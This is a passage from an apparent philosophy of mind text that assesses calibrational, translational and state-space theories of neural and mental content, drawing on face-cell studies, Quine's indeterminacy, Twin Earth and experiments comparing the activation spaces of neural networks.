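In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) gives the most detailed reply. He reads Egan as counting content as part of a scientific theory only if the theory distinguishes inner states by their content, and only if something other than the scientist's convenience fixes that content. He accepts both conditions and argues that one experiment meets them.

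Chang and Tsao (2017) ran the experiment on macaque monkeys and reported it in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*. They labelled 200 photographs of faces by hand, marking landmarks such as the outline and the positions of the eyes. They then used principal components analysis, a statistical method, to find the combinations of landmarks that varied most from face to face. The leading one combined hairline, face width and the height of the eyes. They kept 25 such dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance, which includes features like skin texture after differences in shape are removed. This let them describe any face with 50 numbers. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, Chang and Tsao showed 2,000 generated faces to two monkeys and recorded from 205 neurons.

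Each cell had an axis, a direction in the 50-dimensional space along which its firing rate rose steadily. On average a cell responded to about six of the 50 dimensions. The rate was proportional to the dot product of the face and the axis, which you get by multiplying each number for the face by the matching number for the axis and adding the results. In a toy version with two dimensions, eye spacing and skin tone, a face might have the values (1, 3). A shape cell with the axis (2, 0) would give 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, and an appearance cell with the axis (0, 2) would give 6. The shape cell would also give 2 for every other face with an eye spacing of 1, whatever its skin tone, so no single cell picks out an individual. Using about 200 real cells together, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at.

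Shape cells were most common in one pair of face areas and appearance cells in another, but each area had some of both. Heemskerk argues that the two kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product, and that Chang and Tsao tell them apart by which features of a face each responds to. A defender of Egan can answer that (2, 0) and (0, 2) are different numbers, so the functions differ. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines those numbers. They come from measuring how the cell responds to outside features, and without that information they would explain nothing about face recognition.

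This doesn't fully refute Egan, because her theory already includes facts about which states correlate with which outside conditions. Heemskerk needs to show that something narrows those facts down, since faces also correlate with hands, which play no part in recognizing a face. He argues that they are narrowed by what the system can take in and what later stages can extract. For example, a neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but connect to cells that treat any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter could tell the colours apart from the neuron's firing, but the animal couldn't, so the neuron doesn't represent the difference for the animal.

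Heemskerk concedes that Chang and Tsao only hypothesize that the monkey's brain reads the cells the way they did. He also concedes that they never define "face" in a testable way, so he agrees with Egan that the word is a gloss when they write of cells that represent faces. The remaining content is a position along certain measured dimensions. In their commentary *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that Chang and Tsao's study cracked the code for faces, and point out that others had long ago reported face cells whose firing varied from one individual's face to another's.

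Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that face cells change how they encode faces about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. They showed macaques about 1,500 faces and 1,400 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. For each face cell they worked out one axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the two axes roughly agreed and pointed towards the region of the space where faces lie. The axis for faces then changed, and in 62% of the cells in one area it reversed along the main dimensions. At the same time, the cells became sensitive to finer facial features. The axis for objects did not change. A decoder trained on the early responses failed completely on the late ones.

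The same firing rate in the same cell therefore goes with "rather like a face" at 90 milliseconds and with a detail of a particular face at 130 milliseconds. An investigator who averages over the whole response will combine the two contents. This shows that calibration can go wrong, but it doesn't refute calibration, because she can include the timing in her description of the state.

The switch also bears on the example of two dots and a curved line, because Shi and colleagues found that it was weaker for objects that merely look like faces. Headless animal bodies didn't trigger it, even though they made the cells fire more strongly than some faces did. The monkey's brain therefore responds differently to faces and near-faces, and this difference doesn't depend on anyone's explanatory aims. Experiments like this can narrow the grain considerably. Egan seems right that the everyday labels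 are a matter of convenience, but the measured dimensions underneath them are more than that.

### Do thermoreceptors report temperature?

Calibration takes the thermometer as its model, but the skin's temperature receptors behave very differently from one. The philosopher Kathleen Akins (1996), in *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states*, used them to attack the assumption that senses describe objective features of the world. Lecture slides from UC San Diego set out the evidence. If you keep one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in tepid water, the tepid water feels colder to the hand that was in the warm. The response to a given temperature also depends on how many receptors a patch of skin has. Each receptor fires most at a certain temperature and less on either side of it, so one firing rate can go with two temperatures. Receptors also respond differently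 to a changing temperature than to a steady one.

This would be a very bad design for a thermometer. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because they signal how conditions affect the animal's own skin and interests. A fast drop in temperature at the face may matter more to an animal than the exact temperature of the air.

Some of the evidence is less damaging to calibrational content than it looks. Suppose a cold receptor fires at the same rate at 20°C and 32°C, while a warm receptor is silent at 20°C and active at 32°C. Their combined activity distinguishes the two temperatures, even though the cold receptor's firing rate alone does not. Uneven numbers of receptors needn't matter either, if later stages of the brain have adjusted to them.

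The case of the two hands is a harder objection, because the whole system responds differently to the same water. But an investigator can still calibrate the system by varying the skin's starting temperature, its present temperature and the speed of the change, and recording how the receptors fire. If their firing depends on these variables in a regular way, it has calibrational content, but the content will be something like "this patch of skin is cooling quickly" rather than "it is 25°C". Akins's argument counts against calibrators who assume that a state must indicate a property with an everyday name.

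A sensation of temperature carries information about the skin and its recent history, which is a problem for Paul Churchland's claim that a trained physicist could directly feel the energy of the air molecules. If she had just come out of a sauna, she would feel a different value in the same room, and she would have to correct for her skin's state and history.

On a more radical reading of Akins, such signals aren't about anything. The UC San Diego slides note that she sometimes describes senses of this kind as "nonrepresentational systems", but suggest that her real complaint is about what they represent. If a signal serves mainly to trigger shivering or a quick withdrawal of the hand, it may be closer to an instruction than a report. A calibration chart can't capture instructions, because it records only what comes before a state, not what the state causes.

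### Tree rings and the demand for use

The width of a tree's rings reliably indicates how good each year's growing season was, so the rings have calibrational content as the Churchlands define it. So do smoke, footprints and the rust on a gate. This might not bother the Churchlands, since their own model was a thermometer, but if nearly everything has such content, having it doesn't explain anything specific to brains.

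The philosopher William Ramsey made this into a general challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He discusses what he calls receptor representations, inner states that theorists count as representing something because that thing regularly activates them, and asks what such a state does that makes it a representation. When someone presses a doorbell, a current runs along a wire and the bell rings. The current reliably correlates with visitors, but we need only the button, the wire and the bell to explain the ringing. If the snake's cells likewise just pass a causal influence from the membrane to the muscles, calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation.

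Something can have a meaning that plays no part in what it causes. In Dretske's example, a soprano's high note breaks a glass, and would have broken it whatever the words meant. His answer, in the milking stool example, was that a state's connection with cows explains why the state is wired to a movement, though it doesn't trigger the movement. That answer doesn't extend to tree rings, because no part of the tree responds to them as a record of past summers, and their match with the weather doesn't explain why they are connected to anything else in the tree.

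In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea similarly argues that a correlation can fix a state's content only if it helps explain how the system performs its task. The activity of the snake's cells meets this condition, because to explain how the snake catches mice in the dark we have to mention both that the cells fire when something warm is moving nearby and that they drive the strike. Activity that spills over from one brain area into its neighbour does not, however accurately an experimenter can decode it. Such cases do occur. Heemskerk cites a study by Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues, who found that only some of what they could decode from brain activity was statistically related to what people then did.

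How much use is enough is less clear. Heemskerk thinks that guiding behaviour is too weak a condition, because a toad's chance of a meal goes up when flies are about even if its brain can extract nothing beyond little black dots. He wants scientists to identify which values later stages can recover from the state. Rupert sets three conditions for a mental representation:

- It belongs to a system whose workings explain intelligent behaviour.
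- It helps to guide behaviour partly through its connection with the things it represents.
- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processing, such as learning from errors by back-propagation.

NETtalk's hidden units satisfy Rupert's last condition because they acquired their role through back-propagation, but the snake's cells may not if evolution alone wired them to its strike. This result is odd, but Rupert could accept it, because he is defining mental representation and takes no view on whether simpler detectors represent in some other sense. A biologist who wants to explain hunting has no strong reason to adopt the condition.

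Calibration needs a condition of use, which the bare rule lacks. Adding one excludes tree rings but still includes the pit organ. An investigator then has to trace a state's effects as well as its causes, so the method largely loses one of its attractions, that she could calibrate a state without knowing what the rest of the brain does with it.

### Unicorns, electrons and numbers

No brain state has ever reliably indicated a unicorn, because unicorns don't exist. If a person's "unicorn" state regularly occurs with anything, it occurs with pictures, tapestries and stories, but the state isn't about those things. The same difficulty arises for the thoughts of chemists who believed in phlogiston.

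Fodor could reply that unicorns would set off the unicorn state if they existed, since a lawful connection can hold between things that never occur. But even if they would, so would a horse with a horn glued to its forehead, and nothing in the actual world settles which of the two the state would track. A more natural answer is that the thought of a unicorn combines simpler parts, such as "horse" and "horn", that do have calibrational content. This seems right but incomplete, because something in the brain must also combine those parts in an orderly way, which would require an inner code or a network that binds items to roles.

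A physicist's judgement that an electron has just gone by has calibrational content, even though nobody sees electrons. Her "electron" state correlates most directly with a trail in a cloud chamber or a figure on a screen. But she has many such routes to it, including her colleagues' reports, and by Fodor's argument about tubas the electron may be the only thing these routes have in common. The theory she has learned maintains the state's connection to electrons, much as a maintained scale connects an instrument's readings to what it measures. Her standing belief that all electrons have the same charge doesn't get its content this way, because she has it whether or not any detector is switched on, and it doesn't vary with anything around her.

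Numbers are the hardest case because they don't cause anything, so a state can't respond to their presence or absence. It can respond to how many things are in view, though. In 2002, Andreas Nieder and his colleagues reported neurons in monkeys that fire most for a particular number of dots. These neurons have calibrational content about small collections of visible things, but that content doesn't extend to the square root of 2 or to the belief that there is no largest prime.

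An adding machine's states can stand for any numbers, but the way the states lead to one another justifies that reading. The Churchlands could use translation for such cases and never claimed that calibration could handle them all. Calibration seems to suit states that vary with the surroundings and that the rest of the system uses, which covers much of perception but little of mathematics.

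## Objections to translational content: rival translations, holism and reference

An adding machine's transitions justify reading its states as numbers, but they may not determine which numbers. The engineer read the four-state box's red state as "one" and its blue state as "three", but she could just as well have read red as "three" and blue as "one".

### A second reading of the box

On the second reading, green still means "zero" and amber still means "two", but blue means "one" and red means "three". The table compares the two readings for four of the box's 16 transitions.

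| What the box does | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Red store, red signal: goes to amber | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6, which becomes 2 |
| Red store, amber signal: goes to blue | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5, which becomes 1 |
| Blue store, amber signal: goes to red | 3 + 2 = 5, which becomes 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Blue store, red signal: goes to green | 3 + 1 = 4, which becomes 0 | 1 + 3 = 4, which becomes 0 |

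The other 12 also come out right on both readings. Swapping "one" and "three" amounts to replacing every number with its negative, because on a clock face with four hours, one hour back from 0 is 3 and three hours back is 1. Going back two hours from 0 gives 2, so 2 is its own negative, and so is 0. Negation respects addition:

−(*a* + *b*) = (−*a*) + (−*b*) (mod 4)

Let T be the first reading and let T′(*x*) = −T(*x*) be the second. Then, for every *x* and *y*:

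T′(*x* ∘ *y*) = −T(*x* ∘ *y*) = (−T(*x*)) + (−T(*y*)) = T′(*x*) + T′(*y*) (mod 4)

So a red store means "the total is one" on one reading and "the total is three" on the other, and no experiment on the box can decide between them. The box's mistakes don't help either, because if a worn contact leaves a red store red after an amber signal, the box has added wrongly on both readings. Davidson's principle of charity, which is to choose the interpretation that makes a speaker mostly right, eliminates the other 22 ways of pairing colours with numbers but leaves both of these.

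In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that human languages have the same problem. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains that the word might apply to rabbits or to temporal stages of rabbits, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is one of its stages. Although a rabbit lasts longer than a stage, the linguist can't settle the matter by pointing twice and asking, "Is this the same gavagai as that?", because she must already have translated "the same" to ask the question. A rival who prefers stages can translate the native phrase she uses as "a stage of the same rabbit as", which fits every answer equally well.

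This claim is stronger than saying that linguists can't find out what people mean. George argues in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that if one assignment of meanings to someone's sentences is correct, many others are equally correct, and no fact favors one over the others. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, distinguishes this thesis about whole sentences from a thesis about what individual terms refer to, and points out that the rabbits illustrate only the second. The box is closer to the first, because its two readings assign two different sentences to the same state.

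### Would more structure or a link to the world help?

Suppose the engineer finds another cable and suspects that signals on it multiply the stored number. She sets the store to red and sends a red signal, and the store stays red. If red is "one", this is correct, because 1 × 1 = 1. If red is "three", the store should have changed to blue, because 3 × 3 = 9, which becomes 1, and blue is "one" on this reading. The second reading seems wrong, since negation preserves addition but not multiplication.

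However, a defender of the second reading can retranslate the cable's signals as "multiply, then take the negative", just as the rival linguist retranslated "the same". Three times three gives 1, whose negative is 3, so the store should stay red, as it does. This translation works for all 16 combinations on the new cable. More structure helps only if the translator isn't free to reinterpret the new parts as well.

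"Multiply" is simpler than "multiply, then take the negative". Calvo Garzon reports that the philosophers Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright both argued, on different grounds, that simplicity can be a guide to truth in a theory of meaning. He rejects their arguments and constructs an alternative theory of reference that he claims is as simple as the standard one. He also thinks that rival mappings survive between neural networks. Simplicity is a good reason for the engineer to use the first reading of the box, but it's harder to say why the reading that is easiest to write down should be what the box's states mean.

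A connection with the outside world does better. Suppose the engineer discovers that the box is attached to a turnstile, which sends a red signal when someone enters and a blue signal when someone leaves. The store starts at green and turns red when one person enters. On the first reading, the store keeps a tally of entries minus exits, which is now 1. On the second, each exit adds one and each entry adds three, so the store must be keeping a tally of exits minus entries. That tally is now −1, which is 3 on a four-hour clock. Both tallies record the same fact, just as a quarter-turn clockwise leaves a dial where three quarter-turns anticlockwise would. The engineer's two readings now differ only in notation.

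Quine accepted that translations can diverge less when a sentence is closely tied to what people are sensing, but his rabbit problem remains because a rabbit and its present stage reflect the same light. Calibration has similar trouble with such fine distinctions, so the problem is no reason to prefer it to translation. The turnstile example does suggest that translation works better when it also takes some account of what causes a state.

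### Mrs T and holism

On the strict definition of a good translation, a single permanent change to the box is enough to leave it without one. If an amber signal always leaves a red store red, the other 15 transitions still match sums, but no pairing of colours with numbers makes all 16 correct. Every state then loses its translation, even green, which wasn't involved in the fault.

Inferential role has the same consequence for beliefs if every inference counts. Block (1998), in *Holism*, defines semantic holism as the view that a sentence gets its meaning from its place in the web of sentences in a whole theory, and mental holism as the corresponding view of beliefs. Suppose one person infers "that's dangerous" from "that's a tiger" and another doesn't. If every inference counts, they mean different things by "tiger", so they aren't really disagreeing about whether tigers are dangerous. Someone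 who learned a new fact about tigers would also change the content of all her old beliefs about them.

Block (1986) argues that a role theorist can't solve this problem by counting only the inferences that belong to a word's definition, such as the one from "tiger" to "animal". If we leave out facts like cats probably purring, the same inferences remain for "cat" and "dog", so the two words get the same meaning. Many philosophers also follow Quine in doubting that there is a principled line between a word's definition and general knowledge about the thing.

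Stephen Stich describes a case that makes holism look both plausible and awkward. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he argues that how we describe a person's belief depends partly on what else that person believes. His example is Mrs T, who was a young woman when President William McKinley was assassinated in 1901 and who gradually lost her memory in old age. Near the end of her life, she would still reply that McKinley was assassinated when asked what had happened to him, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was.

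Most people are reluctant to say that Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated. This supports the idea that role matters, because she had kept the words but lost the inferences. But her memory failed bit by bit, and a definition that allows only "same content" and "different content" has to treat the loss of one particular fact as the point at which the belief disappeared, which would be odd.

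Block suggests giving up that choice and speaking instead of degrees of similarity along several dimensions. He compares this with decision theory, which replaces believing and not believing with degrees of confidence. On this approach, the engineer could say that the faulty box matches addition in 15 cases out of 16.

Stich adds that the kind of similarity that matters depends on the occasion. Believing that McKinley was assassinated might lead a person to infer that he is dead, that someone killed him, that the killer meant to do it, and that McKinley didn't finish his term. It might also lead her to answer "he was assassinated" when someone asks. By the end, Mrs T still gave the answer but made none of the four inferences. A quizmaster would give her the point for the answer, but a nurse who wants to know whether she is mourning McKinley needs to know about the inferences.

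Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, examine this strategy of replacing sameness of meaning with similarity of meaning. One difficulty is that counting shared inferences seems to require sameness after all. To report that Mrs T no longer infers that McKinley is dead, we must already know which of her sentences, if any, means that he is dead. The engineer's method suggests an answer, because she can compare all 24 pairings as wholes and keep the ones that get the most transitions right, without identifying any colour in advance. With the faulty box, the two original readings each score 15, and no other pairing does as well. So we can measure a degree of match without already knowing that any two items mean the same, although ties can still occur. Paul Churchland, whose proposal Fodor and Lepore were discussing, measured similarity geometrically, by comparing positions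 in activation space.

Context-relative similarity therefore seems a good reply to holism for everyday purposes, but it leaves the question of what a state means without a definite answer until we know what the comparison is for. Stich concluded that a science of the mind should do without content. Less drastically, scientists could report the transitions in full and treat the matching sentence as a rough summary.

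### What does the dog believe?

The similarity is always to the translator. An adult who shares her language and sort of education will match her well, Mrs T will match her poorly, and an animal may not match her at all.

Suppose a dog hides a bone by the fence. An hour later it goes back and digs there, but it wouldn't have done so if it had seen someone take the bone away. We would naturally say that the dog believes the bone is buried. The state that makes it dig shares part of the role of our sentence "The bone is buried", since both lead someone who wants the bone to the same patch of ground. But a person who believes that the bone is buried can also infer that there is soil on top of it, that the bone came from an animal, and that someone or something put it there. As far as we know, the dog draws none of these conclusions.

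The translator can narrow down the possible translations by experiment. She might replace the bone with a rubber one, or with a stick that smells of meat, and see which satisfies the dog. She may find that the dog's state groups things in a way that no English word does. Translating it as "bone" would then make the dog's state seem more like ours than it is, but if she rejects every imperfect match, she will have to say, as Davidson does, that the dog has no beliefs. Ryder raises a similar puzzle when he asks whether a blind person, a robot, a chimpanzee and a dog could all share the belief that a certain stop sign is red. It isn't obvious which of the differences between their inner states are differences in content.

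The principle of charity doesn't help much here. Block thinks it should aim to make the subject's beliefs coherent rather than to maximize the number of true ones. If we keep ascribing irrational beliefs to someone, we eventually lose track of what we are ascribing, and if their inferences are too unlike ours, we can't translate them at all. This explains why translation fails for very alien minds, but it doesn't tell us what their states mean. Block accepts such a limit and says he would settle for a "chauvinist" theory, one that covers only human meaning. That is a reasonable aim for a theory of human psychology, but it concedes the objection for dogs.

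A better reply appeals to context-relative similarity. "The dog believes the bone is buried by the fence" predicts very well where the dog will dig, but it predicts poorly what the dog will do with a rubber bone. The sentence is useful as long as we know which predictions to trust.

An early visual area is further from us than a dog is. The vision scientist David Marr described a filter that carries out one of the first steps in seeing. It takes in the brightness at each point of an image and calculates how the brightness changes from place to place. Marr's filter works in two dimensions and also smooths the image, but a single row of brightness values shows the idea. For each inner point, add the values on either side and subtract twice the point's own value:

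| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | – | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | – |

The output changes from positive to negative between points 3 and 4, where the brightness jumps. This change of sign is called a zero-crossing.

"The brightness changes sharply between points 3 and 4" is a better translation of this result than "there is an edge here". A shadow or a change of paint could cause the same jump, and the filter doesn't go on to do anything like infer that one object is in front of another. So part of the problem of parochialism comes from using too small a vocabulary. A translator can use technical English and mathematics as well as the words we use for people's beliefs.

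Even the better translation goes beyond what the filter's role justifies. Egan points out that the same mechanism could perform the same calculation in a system for hearing, where the numbers would relate to sound. The filter's transitions justify the mathematical description but not the word "brightness". To justify that word, an investigator has to find out where the filter gets its inputs.

### Twin Earth

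Putnam's thought experiment about the double on another planet shows that people's words have the same gap. Putnam abbreviates the chemical composition of that planet's water-like liquid as XYZ. In Block's version, he and his double are each standing by a swimming pool when they find their trousers on fire. Each thinks "water puts out fires" and jumps in. Their thoughts have the same role, but Block's is about H₂O and his double's is about XYZ.

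This is a problem for the definition of translational content, on which a state means whatever the matching public sentence means. The double has a belief he would express as "this pool is full of water". The belief's role matches that of our sentence "this pool is full of water", but our sentence is true only of a pool of H₂O, and his pool contains XYZ. We have therefore translated a true belief into a false sentence, even though we matched the roles perfectly.

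Egan describes a similar case for a subsystem, an imaginary visual device called Visua that computes how far away things are. Its states vary with the edges of objects, but in an exact duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently, the same states vary with shadows. Since the two devices perform the same computations, a translator who looks only at their transitions can't tell whether the states represent edges or shadows. Egan invents the word "edgedow" for a property that covers both. We could likewise translate both men's word as "the clear liquid in the rivers", which would make both beliefs true but leave out the difference between the substances the men are thinking about.

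It's disputed how much ordinary talk of beliefs depends on such differences. Stich claimed that it does, but Hewson presents empirical evidence that everyday judgements favour a narrow account, on which what a person believes depends only on what is inside them. If that finding is right, translation by role is closer to everyday practice than Putnam's example suggests. But to say whether a belief is true, we would still need to know what it refers to.

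### Two-factor theories

Block and several other philosophers conclude that meaning has two components. One is inferential role, which on Block's version lies entirely inside the head. The other is a relation between inner symbols and the things they refer to. Either can vary while the other stays the same:

| Pair of expressions | Inferential role | Referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Water" on Earth and "water" on Twin Earth | Same | Different |
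| "Water" and "H₂O", both on Earth | Different | Same |
| "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for one Roman | Different | Same |

Dretske criticized the Churchlands' 1983 paper for trying to get meaning out of processing alone. He compared this to trying to make ice cream without cream, which fails however fast you turn the crank. The cream stands for the relation between a system's states and the outside situations they represent. Block replies that a two-factor theory includes this relation as well as the processing. The Churchlands could have given a similar reply, since calibrational content is itself a relation between states and their surroundings.

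Fodor asked in *Psychosemantics* (1987) what holds the two factors together. If they are independent, a thought could apparently have the inferential role of "four is a prime number" and be true just when water is wet. Block's account offers an answer, because he holds that an expression's role determines what kind of relation to the world counts as reference for it. He uses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If we learned that Moses was a travelling fig merchant who made up the Bible's stories about him, we would conclude that he did none of those things, not that he never existed. So we use the name for whoever stands at the start of the right causal chain, rather than whoever fits the description. This is a fact about how we reason with names, even though our reasoning doesn't determine who was at the start of the chain.

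Gilbert Harman prefers a single factor, an inferential role that extends beyond the skin, so that the role of a person's concept of red includes its part in perceiving red things. Block imagines an astronaut from Earth who lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." Both Block and Harman want to say that the message is false. But at that moment the astronaut's perceptions and actions are connected with XYZ, so Harman has to say that the role depends on the normal context in which the astronaut uses the word. Block suspects that Harman is putting a theory of reference into the outer part of the role, in which case his version and the two-factor version differ only in name.

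Harman's "normal context" plays the same role as the "standard conditions" in the definition of calibrational content. Block also leaves open what the second factor is. One of his candidates is a theory modelled on thermometers, though he sees serious problems with it. For words like "red" and "water", then, the second factor could well be something like calibration. A person's "water" state reliably occurs with H₂O on Earth, while their double's occurs with XYZ on Twin Earth, and translation did not capture this difference.

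But reference isn't always a matter of reliable indication. Block says that he could refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him, even if he misunderstood most of it. A long chain of earlier speakers would then connect his "Aristotle" state to Aristotle. The state wouldn't indicate that Aristotle was nearby, and no investigator could calibrate it by varying whether Aristotle was present. "If … then" needs no referent, and "phlogiston" doesn't have one, so a translator has to rely mostly on their roles. Whenever a thought is about a particular thing or substance, translation must therefore also take account of causes outside the head, but calibration could measure only some of those causes.

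## Content as position in activation space

The distance between two activation vectors doesn't depend on whether one leads to the other. Paul Churchland's later theory of content, state-space semantics, builds on these distances. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland (2007) treats concepts as points, regions or trajectories in activation spaces. On this theory, a concept gets its content from its position relative to the other concepts the network has learned. The theory doesn't require inner sentences, and an investigator doesn't need to find out what each unit responds to.

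### Three instruments in two networks

Suppose that two networks, each with two hidden units, have learned to recognize recordings of trumpets, violins and tubas. No two recordings are the same, so each instrument produces a cluster of activation vectors. Churchland calls the typical point of such a cluster a prototype point. The prototype points might be:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
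| Trumpet | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Violin | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.74, 0.62) |
| Tuba | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.26, 0.48) |

In network 1, the trumpet and the violin differ only on the first unit, by 0.4, so they are 0.4 apart. In network 2, they differ by 0.24 on the first unit and 0.32 on the second, so the distance between them is √(0.24² + 0.32²), which is also 0.4. In both networks, the trumpet and the tuba are 0.3 apart, and the tuba and the violin are 0.5 apart. The three instruments therefore form the same triangle in both networks, but in network 2 it is rotated by about 53 degrees and shifted.

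The individual units of the two networks don't match. Unit 1 of network 1 has an activity of 0.6 for the violin and 0.2 for both brass instruments, so an investigator who calibrated it would call it a violin detector. Neither unit in network 2 behaves like that. On Churchland's account the two networks still have the same three concepts, because the distances between the three points are the same in both networks.

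### What fixes the axes?

Fodor and Lepore raised several objections to this theory, the first of which concerns the axes. In one of Churchland's diagrams, each face has a position along dimensions such as nose width. If we replace nose width with the person's weight, closeness in the space no longer predicts which faces look alike. So the positions seem to have meaning only if the axes do.

Fodor and Lepore argue that Churchland can't explain the meaning of the axes the way he explains the meaning of the points. If "tuba" gets part of its content from its place on a loudness axis, the axis can't get its content from its relation to tubas. If the axis instead gets its content from a causal connection with loud sounds, they ask why "tuba" shouldn't get its content directly from a causal connection with tubas, which would make the space unnecessary.

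The rotated triangle is a partial answer. The two networks' axes respond to different things, but the distances are the same, so we can compare the networks without interpreting the axes. Churchland relies on this, and expects that two real networks will typically share no axes.

But distances depend on the scale of each axis. Suppose an engineer doubles all the weights coming into unit 2 of network 1 and halves all the weights going out of it. If the units follow the activity rule used earlier, unit 2 is now twice as active as before, but the next layer receives the same signals, so the network's output stays the same. The trumpet is now at (0.2, 0.4), the violin at (0.6, 0.4) and the tuba at (0.2, 1). The trumpet used to be closer to the tuba than to the violin, and now it is closer to the violin. If distances fix content, the engineer has changed what the network's states mean without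 changing its output. Churchland therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale to another, which is a version of the original question about the axes.

### Meaning and collateral information

Another of Fodor and Lepore's objections concerns collateral information, which is what a person knows about a subject beyond the meaning of the word for it. One person may think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. If every belief adds a dimension, their spaces have different dimensions, and a defender of the theory needs to explain how much their concepts of Nebraska differ as a result.

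They add a case in which two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks rocks are somewhat animate. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet we would hesitate to say they have similar concepts of a rock.

A measure based on distances does give an answer here. Suppose that rocks and bricks are 0.3 apart on the three shared dimensions, and that the believer in animate rocks also separates them by 0.4 on the animacy dimension. The distance in her space is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the measure will register some difference between the two people. But it can't show whether they mean different things by "rock" or mean the same thing and disagree about rocks.

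Churchland accepts this consequence because he holds that a creature's beliefs help constitute its meanings. He thinks it "a minor marvel" that people understand one another at all. His view is again a form of holism, in which geometry provides the degrees of similarity that Block wanted.

### Can similarity do the work of identity?

Fodor and Lepore also deny that similarity of meaning, however we measure it, could do what a theory of meaning needs sameness of meaning to do:

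- **Truth conditions.** "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it doesn't make the sentence true.
- **Composition.** We understand new phrases because "brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" as to "brown cat". Similarity doesn't carry over reliably from parts to wholes. Cats are like leopards, and leopards are like explosions in being dangerous, but cats aren't like explosions.
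- **Translation.** A language has infinitely many sentences, so a finite translation manual has to build its translations of sentences from its translations of words. It therefore depends on composition.
- **Explanation by belief and desire.** Someone who wants a diamond, and believes that she will get one only if she goes to the jeweller, will normally go. If her belief is about something merely similar to a diamond, such as a zircon, she has no reason to.

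The argument about diamonds seems the weakest. The belief and the desire belong to the same person, so both can involve exactly the same region of her activation space. Churchland needs similarity only to compare her with other people. The argument from composition can be answered similarly, since Smolensky's binding method uses the same vector for "dog" whether the dog is chasing or being chased. Translation between people is a harder problem, because small differences between their words might add up in long sentences.

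The argument about truth conditions is the most serious. The distances between a person's "dead" point and her other points don't determine which people are dead, or even that the point concerns death. Churchland rejects the demand that they should, since he denies that reference should be as central as it is in traditional theories of meaning. Fodor and Lepore expected this response and compared it to a pig in a poke, because it replaces the old problems about meaning with new ones that nobody can yet list.

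### Networks that name colours

In their exchange with Churchland in the 1990s, Fodor and Lepore also doubted that anyone could tell when two different networks had similar state spaces. Laakso and Cottrell studied this problem experimentally in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using measurements of the light from each sample at 12 wavelengths.

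They presented the samples to different networks in four different codes, which they compare to the sense organs of different species:

- The "real" code used 12 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each wavelength.
- The binary code wrote each measurement as eight binary digits, which gave 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian code spread each measurement over five units, with the most activity in the units nearest its value.
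- The sequential code ignored the light and used the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit. The list was in order of colour, so this number still gave some information about the answer.

For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks, each with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. For each network, they recorded the hidden activation vector for every sample and calculated the distance between each pair of vectors. With 627 samples, each network has 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances. To compare two networks, they correlated the two lists of distances. The correlation is 1 if the lists have a perfect increasing linear relation, even if one network's distances are all twice as large, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

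Correlations between networks trained on the same code were all above 0.87. Across the real, binary and Gaussian codes they were all above 0.8, and correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower. A second experiment used all 61 original wavelengths for the real code and varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 for both the real and sequential codes. The average correlation between hidden and input distances was only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden distances weren't just copies of the input distances.

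This is good evidence that the number of units and the starting weights make little difference. The evidence about different "species" is weaker. Distances between inputs in the real and Gaussian codes correlated at nearly 1 before any training, so those two species had almost the same senses. Only the sequential code was very different, and in the second experiment networks trained on it had a correlation of about 0.3 with those trained on the real code. Laakso and Cottrell attributed the low correlation to shorter training.

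A correlation of 0.8 is also less impressive than it sounds, because all the networks had learned the same five categories. Suppose two networks each put the five colours in tight clusters, with the same number of samples in each cluster and distances within a colour close to zero. If distances between samples of different colours varied by about a quarter around their average, the correlation would be about 0.76 even with no agreement between the networks about which colours are close together. High correlations may therefore mainly reflect agreement about which samples are the same colour, and only partly agreement about how the colours are related.

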